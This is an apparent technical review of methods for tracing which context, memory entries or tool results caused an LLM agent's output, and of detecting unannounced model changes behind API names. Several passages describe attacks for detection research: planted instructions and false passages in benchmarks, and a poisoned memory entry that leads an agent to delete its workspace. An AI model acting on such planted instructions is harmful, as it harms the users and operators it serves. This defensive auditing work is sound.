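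*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns a coefficient for each attention head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effects of real ablations. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Afterwards, scoring a reply takes less than half the time of one pass. After about 2,000 replies, AT2 has used less compute in total, including training, than running 32 ablations for every reply. The coefficients are specific to one model, so the shop should expect to retrain them after a model update.

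When several passages call for the same answer, the model's attention spreads over all of them and each appears less important. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effect by averaging scores over 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. Each sample is less likely than the full context to contain all the competing copies. AttnTrace also counts only the five tokens with the highest attention in each passage, because the weights on the rest are mostly noise.

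The *AttnTrace* experiments compared these methods on one small Llama model. In the MuSiQue dataset the planted texts were instructions, and in HotpotQA they were passages written to support a false answer. The percentages show how many of the planted texts each method found:

| Method | Instructions found | Seconds per reply | False passages found | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 77% | 4.2 | 77% | 2.1 |
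| Leave-one-out | 13% | 192.1 | 27% | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 60% | 410.7 | 74% | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 77% | 403.7 | 80% | 135.3 |
| AT2 | 71% | 2.6 | 66% | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 81% | 21.7 | 95% | 8.1 |

Planted texts are useful for testing because the researchers know where they are, but they are more conspicuous than most real causes. An instruction to give a particular answer to a particular question stands out from a novel or a meeting transcript, whereas an old note about return periods looks like any other note. The table is therefore stronger evidence that AttnTrace can find an attack than that it would identify the shop's memory entry.

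AttnTrace also cannot show that an element made the reply less likely, because average attention weights are never negative. The policy passage would receive a positive score because the model attended to it, even though removing it makes "60 days" more likely. The shop would need an ablation to discover this. A sensible procedure is to use attention to pick a handful of candidates, then test those by removing them.

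#### Scores for single words

A customer may complain about one number in a long reply, and one sentence in the context may contain several facts. ContextCite can treat individual words as sources, but this requires more ablations and makes its linear formula less accurate, probably because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a simpler predictor. It stores a numerical summary of the words before each token in the context. To explain a token in the reply, it finds the places in the context where the preceding words are most similar to those before that token, and checks which token came next there. Exact Shapley values for this predictor can be calculated quickly, without sampling. On 197 examples in which people had marked the right passage for key words, TokenShapley chose correctly in 82% to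 85% of cases, against 62% to 71% for a method that compares the model's internal representations.

These are Shapley values of the substitute predictor, and they may not describe the model that wrote the reply. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports an LDS of only 0.11 to 0.12 for TokenShapley on HotpotQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for ContextCite. TokenShapley is good at finding where a word appears in the context, which is closer to corroborating the output than to identifying what caused it. It also needs tokens to match exactly, so if the memory entry had said "two months", TokenShapley would have found no "60" to match. The stored summaries come from the customer's text and may expose private information, as Xiao and colleagues warn.

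### Knowledge already in the model

An element can also receive a low score because the model can produce the same information from its training. Suppose 60-day return periods were so common in the training data that the model gave "60 days" a probability of 0.88 without the memory entry. Removing the entry would then lower the logit by only 0.20, the same score that each duplicate received above. An irrelevant element could also have this score. To tell these cases apart, the analyst can remove every element that mentions 60 days. If the probability drops sharply, each copy scored low because another copy still supplied the answer. If it stays high, the model can produce the answer from its weights or from the remaining text.

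Trinh and colleagues studied this problem under controlled conditions with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They trained a copy of each of three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then built 1,987 test questions, each with a context of six segments, three from those documents and three from documents the copy had never seen. This let them compare the methods' scores before and after a model had learned some of the material.

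They defined four metrics. The first, the base-model context attribution score, tests the original model and combines two quantities:

- *utility* = (accuracy with only the top segments − accuracy with no context) / *G*
- *removal impact* = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top segments) / *G*

Here *G* is the gain in accuracy from having the full context rather than none. The score is the square root of utility × removal impact, so it is high only if the chosen segments are both sufficient and necessary for the right answer. Cross-model consistency measures how closely the segment rankings before and after training agree, with most weight on the top ranks. The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of these two metrics. Source separation precision is the share of segments that a method correctly labels as known from training or new in the context.

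The consistency of the rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random rankings of six segments would score about a third, so the worst results were barely better than chance. The best separation precision was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. TracLLM was usually best at finding segments that were sufficient and necessary, but its rankings were among the least consistent.

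Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge. This is right if a score should measure how much relevant knowledge a segment contains. It is less clear if a score should measure what caused a particular reply, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it. Low consistency may then accurately reflect a change in the model. The separation test is also demanding, because the methods were never designed to produce labels and the researchers had to add their own rule to derive them from the scores.

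People may misread a low score as a sign that a passage is unnecessary. If the shop's model had learned the 30-day rule, the policy passage might score close to zero, and an engineer might delete it. When the policy next changed, the model would keep giving the old period from its weights. The top-*k* drop and the LDS would not reveal this risk, because both measure only the effect of removing text.

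### Influence through the reply's own words

A model's output also depends on what it has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a reply stating that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. The birth year comes from the context, but the age follows from the birth year already in the reply. When the analyst removes the source but keeps the reply's first sentence, the probability of "34" hardly changes. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, even though the age ultimately comes from the context.

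The boots reply might open with a sentence such as "Good news, you still have time". That sentence would likewise keep "60" probable after the analyst removed the memory entry, so the entry's score for the number would be too low. One remedy is to score the opening sentence as well and add the influence the entry had through it. Suppose 50% of the influence on "60 days" came directly from the memory entry, 40% from the opening sentence and 10% from elsewhere, and that 90% of the influence on the opening sentence came from the memory entry. The entry's total share would be 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.86.

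CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, extends this calculation to a whole reply. It builds a network in which each generated piece has incoming links from the context and from earlier pieces, with weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. The result depends on the method that supplied the weights. Because the weights are shares of a total, they don't show whether an element made the reply more or less likely.

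Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 on models that write out their reasoning before answering, attributing the final answer to sentences in that reasoning as well as to the context. This could show that the boots answer depended on a sentence such as "the note gives this customer 60 days". The shop could do this only if its provider released the full reasoning text. An agent that works in many steps raises the same problem on a larger scale.

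### What a score is an answer to

The memory entry's effect on "60 days" is 0.85 as a change in probability, 2.89 in log-probability and 5.14 in logits. All three figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret without their scales. They also depend on temperature. If the figures in the table hold at a temperature of 1, and "30" and "60" are the only plausible tokens, the shop's actual setting of 0.7 divides every logit by 0.7. This raises the probability of the error in the full context from 0.90 to 0.96, and the memory entry's effect in logits from 5.14 to 7.35.

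The answer also depends on which comparison is made. Removing the memory entry shows whether the error depended on it. Replacing the entry with one that says "30 days" shows whether a correction would have prevented the error, which is closer to what the shop wants to know. The customer might ask why the assistant said "60" rather than "30", which requires looking only at the relative odds of those two numbers. An auditor might ask about the whole reply, including its friendly tone, which could depend more on the system prompt than on any return period.

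Nguyen's phrase "attribution contract" is a good name for a written statement of these choices. For each score, the statement should give the words being explained, the elements compared, what replaced a removed element, whether the earlier words of the reply stayed fixed, and the scale and temperature. Without it, someone could compare a score of 2.89 from one month with 5.14 from the next and report a change in the model when only the method had changed.

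### What attribution needs from the log

To run an ablation months later, an analyst needs the full rendered prompt, the exact tokens of the reply and access to the same model version. The log also has to mark where each element of the prompt begins and ends, or the analyst would have to guess which words came from memory entry 418. The template's code is useful too, because removing the entry by hand could leave an empty heading such as "What we know about this customer", which might itself affect the reply.

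If the provider returns the probabilities of the reply's tokens, the shop should store them. They take little space, and the analyst can use them to check the reconstructed context. If "60 days" had a probability of 0.90 with the full context in September but has 0.40 with the rebuilt version, something is missing or the model has changed, and any attribution would be unreliable. Storing the attention weights is rarely practical. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a 200-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt involves about two billion weights, or 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. An analyst with access to the model can recalculate them from the text.

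#### When the provider withholds probabilities

The ablation described above requires the probability of the original reply under each altered context. Many companies can only send a prompt to their provider and receive a new reply. Some providers also return probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated, but these are not enough if the altered context leads to different words. Without the original reply's probabilities, a company cannot run ContextCite or AttriBoT on the provider's model in their standard form. Methods based on attention are also unavailable because they need access to the model's internals.

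The company can instead generate many replies under each context and count how often the error appears. Twenty runs with the memory entry and 20 without would easily reveal a fall from 0.90 to 0.05. Smaller effects require many more runs. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.88 would take about 2,000 runs under each condition just to make the difference twice its standard error. A variant of TracLLM measures how closely each new reply's wording matches the original. The test with Bob's favourite phrase used this variant on GPT-4o-mini, so it can work, but wording is a crude measure here because "60 days" and "30 days" differ by a single character.

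Another option is to analyse the reply with an open model as a stand-in. Wang and colleagues used a small Llama model to trace replies by closed models, including GPT-5, and found 92% of the planted instructions and 97% of the planted false passages. Such texts tend to influence many models in the same way. The shop's case is harder, because models may differ in how readily they follow a stored note over a policy. AttriBoT's high correlations do not rule this out, since they are between models from the same family. Before relying on a stand-in, the shop should check that it also gives "60 days" a high probability in the full context, because otherwise its scores describe a model that would not have made the error.

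#### When the model has gone

Once a provider has retired a model version, nobody without its weights can test how that version would have responded to a different context. Running the ablations on its successor shows what the successor depends on, which may be different. A company that runs an open model can keep the weights and serving software, but one that buys access has to test the version while it is still available, for example by running the ablations as soon as a complaint arrives and saving the results with the generation record. If the shop receives the boots complaint on 23 September and waits until the June version has been retired, it can still show that only the memory entry contained "60 days", but it can no longer measure whether removing the entry would have changed the answer.

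## Following influence through an agent's tools, memory and steps

An ablation shows which parts of one context shaped one output. This is often not enough for an agent, because the source of an error may have left the context by the time the error does damage. Suppose an agent reads a web page at step 3, saves a summary to memory at step 5, and uses that summary to choose a tool call at step 40. By then the page has left the context, so an ablation at step 40 can identify the summary but not the page.

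Scoring a single step can also undervalue an element that mainly affects later steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests documents in multi-step searches by deleting one from the results at one step and letting the agent continue. It reports that a document's usefulness under static scoring does not predict its causal effect on the rest of the search. For example, a page that contains no part of the answer may supply the name that the agent searches for next.

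The boots case has several steps too. On 21 September the customer writes, "You said I have 60 days, so please arrange a collection." The assistant books a courier, the warehouse refuses the boots, and the customer complains two days later. The booking contains only an order number, an address and a date, so the shop has to work back through two earlier conversations to explain it.

### Provenance graphs

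A provenance graph records where information came from and what an agent did with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, divide its nodes into items with content, such as prompts, memory entries, tool results and replies, and events, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes. Directed edges connect the nodes, and the survey defines nine kinds:

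| Edge | Meaning | In the boots case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | The model call on 9 September received memory entry 418 |
| Generate | A step produced an item | That call produced the 60-day reply |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | Version 7 of the returns policy replaced version 6 |
| Derive | Content came from transforming other content | The period in entry 418 came from policy version 6 |
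| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | The belief in a 60-day period caused the courier booking |
| Depend-on | Something shaped what a step did | The number in the reply depended on entry 418 |
| Support | One item justifies another | Entry 418 supports "60 days" |
| Contradict | Two items conflict | Policy version 7 conflicts with entry 418 |
| Invalidate | An item makes a stored one unusable | Policy version 7 invalidates the period in entry 418 |

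Software can log "use" and "generate" edges as the agent runs, and "update" edges if the memory store keeps versions. It cannot log a "depend-on" edge, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It usually cannot log a "trigger" edge either, unless software starts the step automatically after some event. A person or a model has to judge whether one item supports, contradicts or invalidates another. More detailed logging therefore does not reveal causes. The survey recommends that a company with a limited audit budget log each step and spend the rest on making steps rerunnable, rather than on recording every token.

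To trace a bad action backward, an analyst finds everything used by the model call that led to it, then whatever produced those items, and continues until reaching an original source, such as a customer's message or a published policy. To trace a contaminated item forward, the analyst finds every call that used it and everything those calls produced.

### The history of the 60-day note

Tracing backward from the courier booking, the shop finds two paths to entry 418. The model call used the entry directly. It also used the customer's message, which repeated the reply of 9 September, and that reply had used entry 418. The entry's record leads to a chat on 14 April, in which the assistant had retrieved version 6 of the returns policy. That version gave customers 60 days and was in force until 1 July, so the note was true when the assistant wrote it.

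Tracing forward from entry 418 gives a list of every conversation that used it:

- On 2 June the assistant told the customer that the return period was 60 days, which was still correct.
- On 29 July it used the foot injury to recommend a roomy pair of boots, and return periods did not come up.
- On 9 September it gave the wrong period.
- On 21 September it booked the courier.

The shop needs to put right only the last two.

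Many memory systems do not keep enough history for this. *TrajWiki* (2026) notes that they rarely save updates as fixed snapshots linked to the conversations that justified them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a design that overwrites old values and deletes messages after processing them, so nobody can trace a fact to its source. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends storing the source, time, author, supporting evidence, type of transformation, confidence and update history with every memory entry. The most useful detail for entry 418 is the policy version, which would have let the shop find every note based on version 6 on the day version 7 took effect.

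#### When a source changes

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tether, a memory system that makes this check automatic. When an agent saves a verification result, Tether also saves the exact versions of the things it depends on. Before the agent reads the result again, Tether follows these links through the whole store and marks the result as unsettled if anything behind it has failed or has a newer version. If the shop's memory had treated return periods the same way, the assistant would have had to check the policy from 1 July onwards.

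The researchers tested Tether on simulated histories in which, for example, a software library passes a check and someone later revokes a signing key it relies on. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items affected by such a failure elsewhere. With Tether it published 0.3%, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Tether needs the links between facts, however, and the share published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the dependency and the check appeared in separate conversations.

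Correcting a source does not remove the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 facts about a fictional supply chain, six of them wrong, and let them save conclusions drawn from those facts. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, 90.7% of answers were right. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

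They also asked a model to record which memories supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the links from a corrected fact led to only about half of the conclusions that had drawn on it. But across all chain lengths, the links led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that the correction made wrong, compared with about two thirds for the same number of random links. The model's links worked because they nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion. Suppose a customer gets free returns either as a gold member or by spending over £100. If the record lists only the membership, a change in spending cannot make the conclusion wrong while the membership lasts.

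An incomplete record like this can be good enough for finding notes to correct, but not for an auditor who wants to know everywhere a note was used. The test is also easier than a shop's memory would be, because explicit rules connected the facts to the conclusions, and notes from a chat rarely come with such rules.

### Copied data and influence on a decision

When an agent copies information, an analyst can search for matching text, such as "60 days" in the memory entry and the reply. When information affects a decision, there may be no matching text to find. For example, if an agent escalates a case whenever an email contains the word "urgent", the email causes the escalation, but the tool call may contain only a case number. The courier booking similarly mentions no return period.

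*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) records the origin of copied data when the model calls a tool. It adds fields to each tool's definition in which the model must list the sources of every argument and label its value as verbatim, derived or generated. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. Because the model's report may be wrong, the software also searches for each value in the raw text of earlier untrusted results. In the boots case, this could show where the order number came from, but not why the assistant booked a courier.

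NeuroTaint, from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, covers both kinds of influence. It adapts taint tracking, a security technique that labels data from untrusted sources and follows the labels through a program. It works offline, from the full log of a finished run:

1. It labels the results of tools that the operator has listed as untrusted, such as web searches. If the agent saves some of this content to memory, the label stays with it and reappears when a later session retrieves the entry.
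2. When the agent makes a sensitive tool call, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the labelled content. It checks for a unique marker inserted into the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in smaller pieces of it.
3. If nothing matches, it shows a language model the original history and a copy with the labelled content replaced by a neutral placeholder. It asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

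Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content really did influence a sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence:

| Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a decision, detected | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
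| Influence across sessions or agents, detected | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| All real influence, detected | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Same topic but no influence, false alarms | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All scenarios without influence, false alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES.

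The 14 false alarms on shared topics suggest that the shop could have the same problem. Its policy and its memory entry are both about return periods, so a similarity search on a reply about return periods could implicate the policy as well as the memory entry. The overall false-alarm rate may also be too low, because Cai and colleagues raised the threshold for similar meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the scenarios without influence, the detector used information that a real auditor would not have.

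The third step is also not a real counterfactual test, because one model only predicts what another would do. But NeuroTaint adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so an analyst could use it to choose which influences to test by rerunning the agent.

### A graph for security audits

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common graph format called Agent-BOM, named after the "bill of materials" that lists the components of a piece of software. The graph has two layers. One holds lasting components such as the model, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and the other holds the temporary states of a run: inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges between the layers show, for example, which action wrote to which memory. Nodes and edges also have security attributes, such as whether a source is trusted and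 whether a user confirmed an action.

Each audit rule specifies where to start, what to trace backward, what to trace forward, and which conditions make the path a violation. In one example, an attacker disguises a file-deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the command and deletes its own workspace. The audit starts at the memory write and traces the command back to the attacker's input. It then starts from the deletion, finds the same command in the tool's input, and traces it back to the memory entry. The tool's result confirms the deletion.

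Li and colleagues reconstructed four such attack chains on the agent platform OpenClaw, covering all ten risks on a widely used list from the security organisation OWASP. They reported no detection or false-alarm rates, so the test shows that the graph can represent attacks whose steps the researchers already knew, but not how reliably it would reveal unknown ones.

The published rules also focus on malicious or untrusted content, whereas entry 418 came from the shop's own policy. The shop would need another rule that traces any reply giving a return period back through memory and raises an alert if the policy version it leads to has expired. The format could express this rule, provided the log contained the memory's source. Li and colleagues warn that missing records of memory access or context assembly leave gaps in the graph.

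### From a recorded path to a cause

A "use" edge shows only that an item was available. All four conversations on the shop's list have the same edge from entry 418, including the one about roomy boots, where the return period was irrelevant. The model's written reasoning, which the survey by Wang and colleagues classes as a self-report, can't establish whether an item influenced the output either, because it may omit the real cause. The same problem weakens any graph that includes reasoning as a node, as Agent-BOM does.

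A stronger test is to change one thing and run the agent again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the moment before a chosen step by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces the agent's next action and lets the agent continue five times. As a control, it also makes five continuations from the agent's original action. The effect of the change is

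success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

Without the control, an analyst might credit the change with a success that the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

This procedure needs an environment that behaves the same way every time, but a shop's systems change. By October the order has closed and the delivery slots are different. The shop would need either a snapshot of its systems from 21 September or the recorded results of each tool call. It would also need a way to simulate the booking so that the test does not send a second courier.

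Recorded results are useful only while the new run stays close to the old one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action and ran the agent again. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action only about a quarter of the time and were already on quite different pages. The log has no results for pages the original agent never visited, so testing the next decision is safer than testing a long sequence of events. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests memories this way. It restores the same state for two runs, one with the original memory and one with an altered memory, compares their first actions, and takes the majority result of three such pairs.

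#### Several paths to one action

The note influenced the courier booking through two paths, so changing only one may have no effect. If the analyst corrects entry 418 to 30 days, the customer's message still says that the shop promised 60. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates such paths by giving either the correct or the erroneous reply to the memory updater and, independently, to the process that generates the next question. The shop could likewise test all four combinations of correct and erroneous notes and messages. If the assistant stops booking the courier only when both are correct, either error was enough to cause the booking. Chae and colleagues found the same weakness in lineage graphs that keep a fact only if changing it alone would alter the conclusion.

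Testing every edge soon becomes impractical. If each of 40 steps adds one item and every model call receives all the items so far, the graph has 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 "use" edges. Testing each edge with five continuations would take 4,100 runs, not counting controls or combinations. For the booking, backward tracing and a search for "60 days" reduce the candidates to the note and the customer's message. Testing their four combinations five times each takes 20 runs.

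## Detecting a change in the system behind a model name

The reruns described so far assume that the model the shop calls in October is the one that answered the customer in September. The generation record gives a version dated 3 June, but this doesn't prove that the model is the same, because a model name only determines where the provider sends a request. The reply also depends on the provider's own prompts, safety filters, default settings, serving software and hardware, and on how it routes requests to servers. The provider can change any of these, or the weights themselves, without changing the name.

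Most such changes are routine maintenance. Providers also try new versions on some users first and apply different rules in different countries, so two companies using the same model name on the same day can reach different systems.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the missing property referential stability. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the system configuration that an identifier *i* refers to under circumstances *c*, such as a date, region or account type. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A name can therefore be stable enough for an afternoon's test but not for an audit that someone will rely on a year later.

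They call a claim about a system "bound" if the identifier still leads to the configuration the claim describes. Suppose the shop finds in September that its assistant gives the correct return period in 98% of test conversations, and the provider changes a filter in October. The finding may still be true of the September system, but it is now unbound because nobody can reach that system to check. Regulators have the same difficulty. The European Commission opened proceedings after reports that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

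### The provider's own fingerprint

The most detailed identifier Ristea and Mavroudis found is OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code sent with each reply. OpenAI says it identifies the configuration that served the request, and has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change.

The test used 69,600 codes collected from six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. Each round sent one name the same prompt 100 times, at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and from a single account. Any variation in the codes therefore came from OpenAI's side.

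| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated names, which developers use to get a fixed version, returned dozens of codes, so the code can't serve as a stable reference. The test did not compare the replies, so it doesn't show whether gpt-4.1 behaved differently under its 223 codes. A large service may run several software builds on different groups of servers and move requests between them, and a new code may reflect a patch with no visible effect. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so an outsider cannot be sure that a new safety filter would change it.

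The codes do give some information about the model version. The undated gpt-4o and the version dated August 2024 shared 121 codes, 94% of the dated version's total, which fits OpenAI's documented practice of sending requests for the undated name to that version. Different dated versions shared no codes. A company that requests an undated name could therefore suspect a move to a newer version if all the codes changed at once. This use has a limited future because OpenAI has deprecated the field containing the codes and omits it from its newer interface.

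### Log-probability tracking

An outsider can instead look for changes in what the system returns. Comparing two replies is not enough, since identical requests can get different answers, so the tester has to compare many responses from each period. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a prompt that consists of the single letter "x":

1. Send the prompt and request one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. Providers that offer these return between 5 and 20.
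2. Repeat this to collect *N* responses from an earlier period and *N* from a later one.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, assign it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
5. Calculate *S*, the average absolute difference between the two periods:

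*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(earlier) − *ā*ᵢ(later)|,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *ā*ᵢ is the average for token *i*.

6. Pool the 2*N* responses, divide them at random into two groups of *N* and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages are −0.50 and −1.20 in September and −0.62 and −1.05 in October, so *S* is (0.12 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.135. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give an *S* at least that large, the *p*-value is 0.003, and ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the difference.

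One letter can be enough because retraining a model usually changes weights throughout it, which shifts the token scores even for unrelated prompts. To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They compared methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

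Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and Model Equality Testing, which compares whole replies, reached 0.670. The confidence intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's overall lead in accuracy is uncertain. Its advantages in price and in sensitivity to small changes are much clearer. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 a year with tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing. When the researchers deleted weights from a model, tracking reliably detected the change with as few as one weight in 1,024 deleted, while the algebra questions did so only when about one in 16 was deleted.

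#### Results on commercial services

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from one of 10 providers, by querying them hourly for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download a fixed copy.

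The providers did not confirm the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

The strict threshold also made the monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The monitoring detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, so a large shift on this prompt is unlikely, but smaller ones could have gone undetected. If the monitoring had covered the period of the later fingerprint survey, the results might have shown whether new codes coincided with changes in output.

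The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens replies. It would probably also miss a change to a filter for questions about refunds, because the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger one. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log-probabilities the method needs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each query more expensive.

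### Comparing the replies themselves

When log-probabilities are unavailable, the tester has only the text of the replies to compare. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that collects replies to the same prompts from a reference system and from the system under test. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The test checks whether replies differ more between the two systems than within each one.

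The version that worked best measures similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" match at three of four words, a similarity of 0.75. The distance between two systems *P* and *Q* is

average similarity within *P* + average similarity within *Q* − 2 × average similarity between *P* and *Q*.

If the old system always gave the first sentence and the new one always gave the second, the distance would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5. Two identical systems would have a distance of zero, apart from sampling error. As in log-probability tracking, the tester can shuffle the replies to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

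With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. The replies from one endpoint differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

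The test's low score against log-probability tracking is consistent with these results, because that comparison included much smaller changes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried the test on endpoints whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints and missed 18.67% of substitutions. A pass is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The test still has one clear advantage for the shop, because it works with any prompts, including questions about return periods.

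#### Questions on which the model is undecided

A tester can reduce the cost by choosing prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and the temperature is 0.01. Each has a probability of 50%. If an update raises one score by 0.02, that token's probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−0.02 / 0.01)), or 88%. If its score had already been a full point ahead, its probability would have been almost exactly 100% both before and after the update, and the tester would not have noticed the change.

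*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds such prompts by trial and error. Its method, B3IT, sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then checks for changes with three new answers to each. On altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 for $67. The team found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints it searched.

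They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. An application that kept using the old name would have received answers from the new model.

#### Checking a reseller

Many companies buy access to models through a reseller, or relay, which may substitute a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the relay to pick repeatedly from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The test compares this pattern with one from a trusted endpoint, and gives most weight to the questions with the strongest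 differences. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests. Audits of four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048 each. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It can also raise an alarm when the relay serves the right model with a different hidden prompt or settings, so an alarm does not prove fraud.

The opposite error, in which the fingerprint matches but the model performs worse, may matter more to a customer. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers they tested, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. They suspect the resellers cut the model's reasoning to save money. A company therefore needs to test the model's performance on the tasks it cares about as well as the model's identity.

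### A reversed result under a dated name

A 2026 experiment shows how hard it can be to explain a change after the fact. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that learns from another model's verdicts. The agent chooses among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o judges whether the result is better than a standard answer. After a win, the agent becomes more likely to choose that approach again. Liu measured whether training on text tasks changed the preferences that the agent later formed on visual tasks:

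*γ* = ‖*w*(text, then visual) − *w*(visual only)‖ / ‖*w*(visual only)‖,

where *w* is the list of weights that the agent gives to the 11 approaches and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A value of zero means that the earlier training left no trace.

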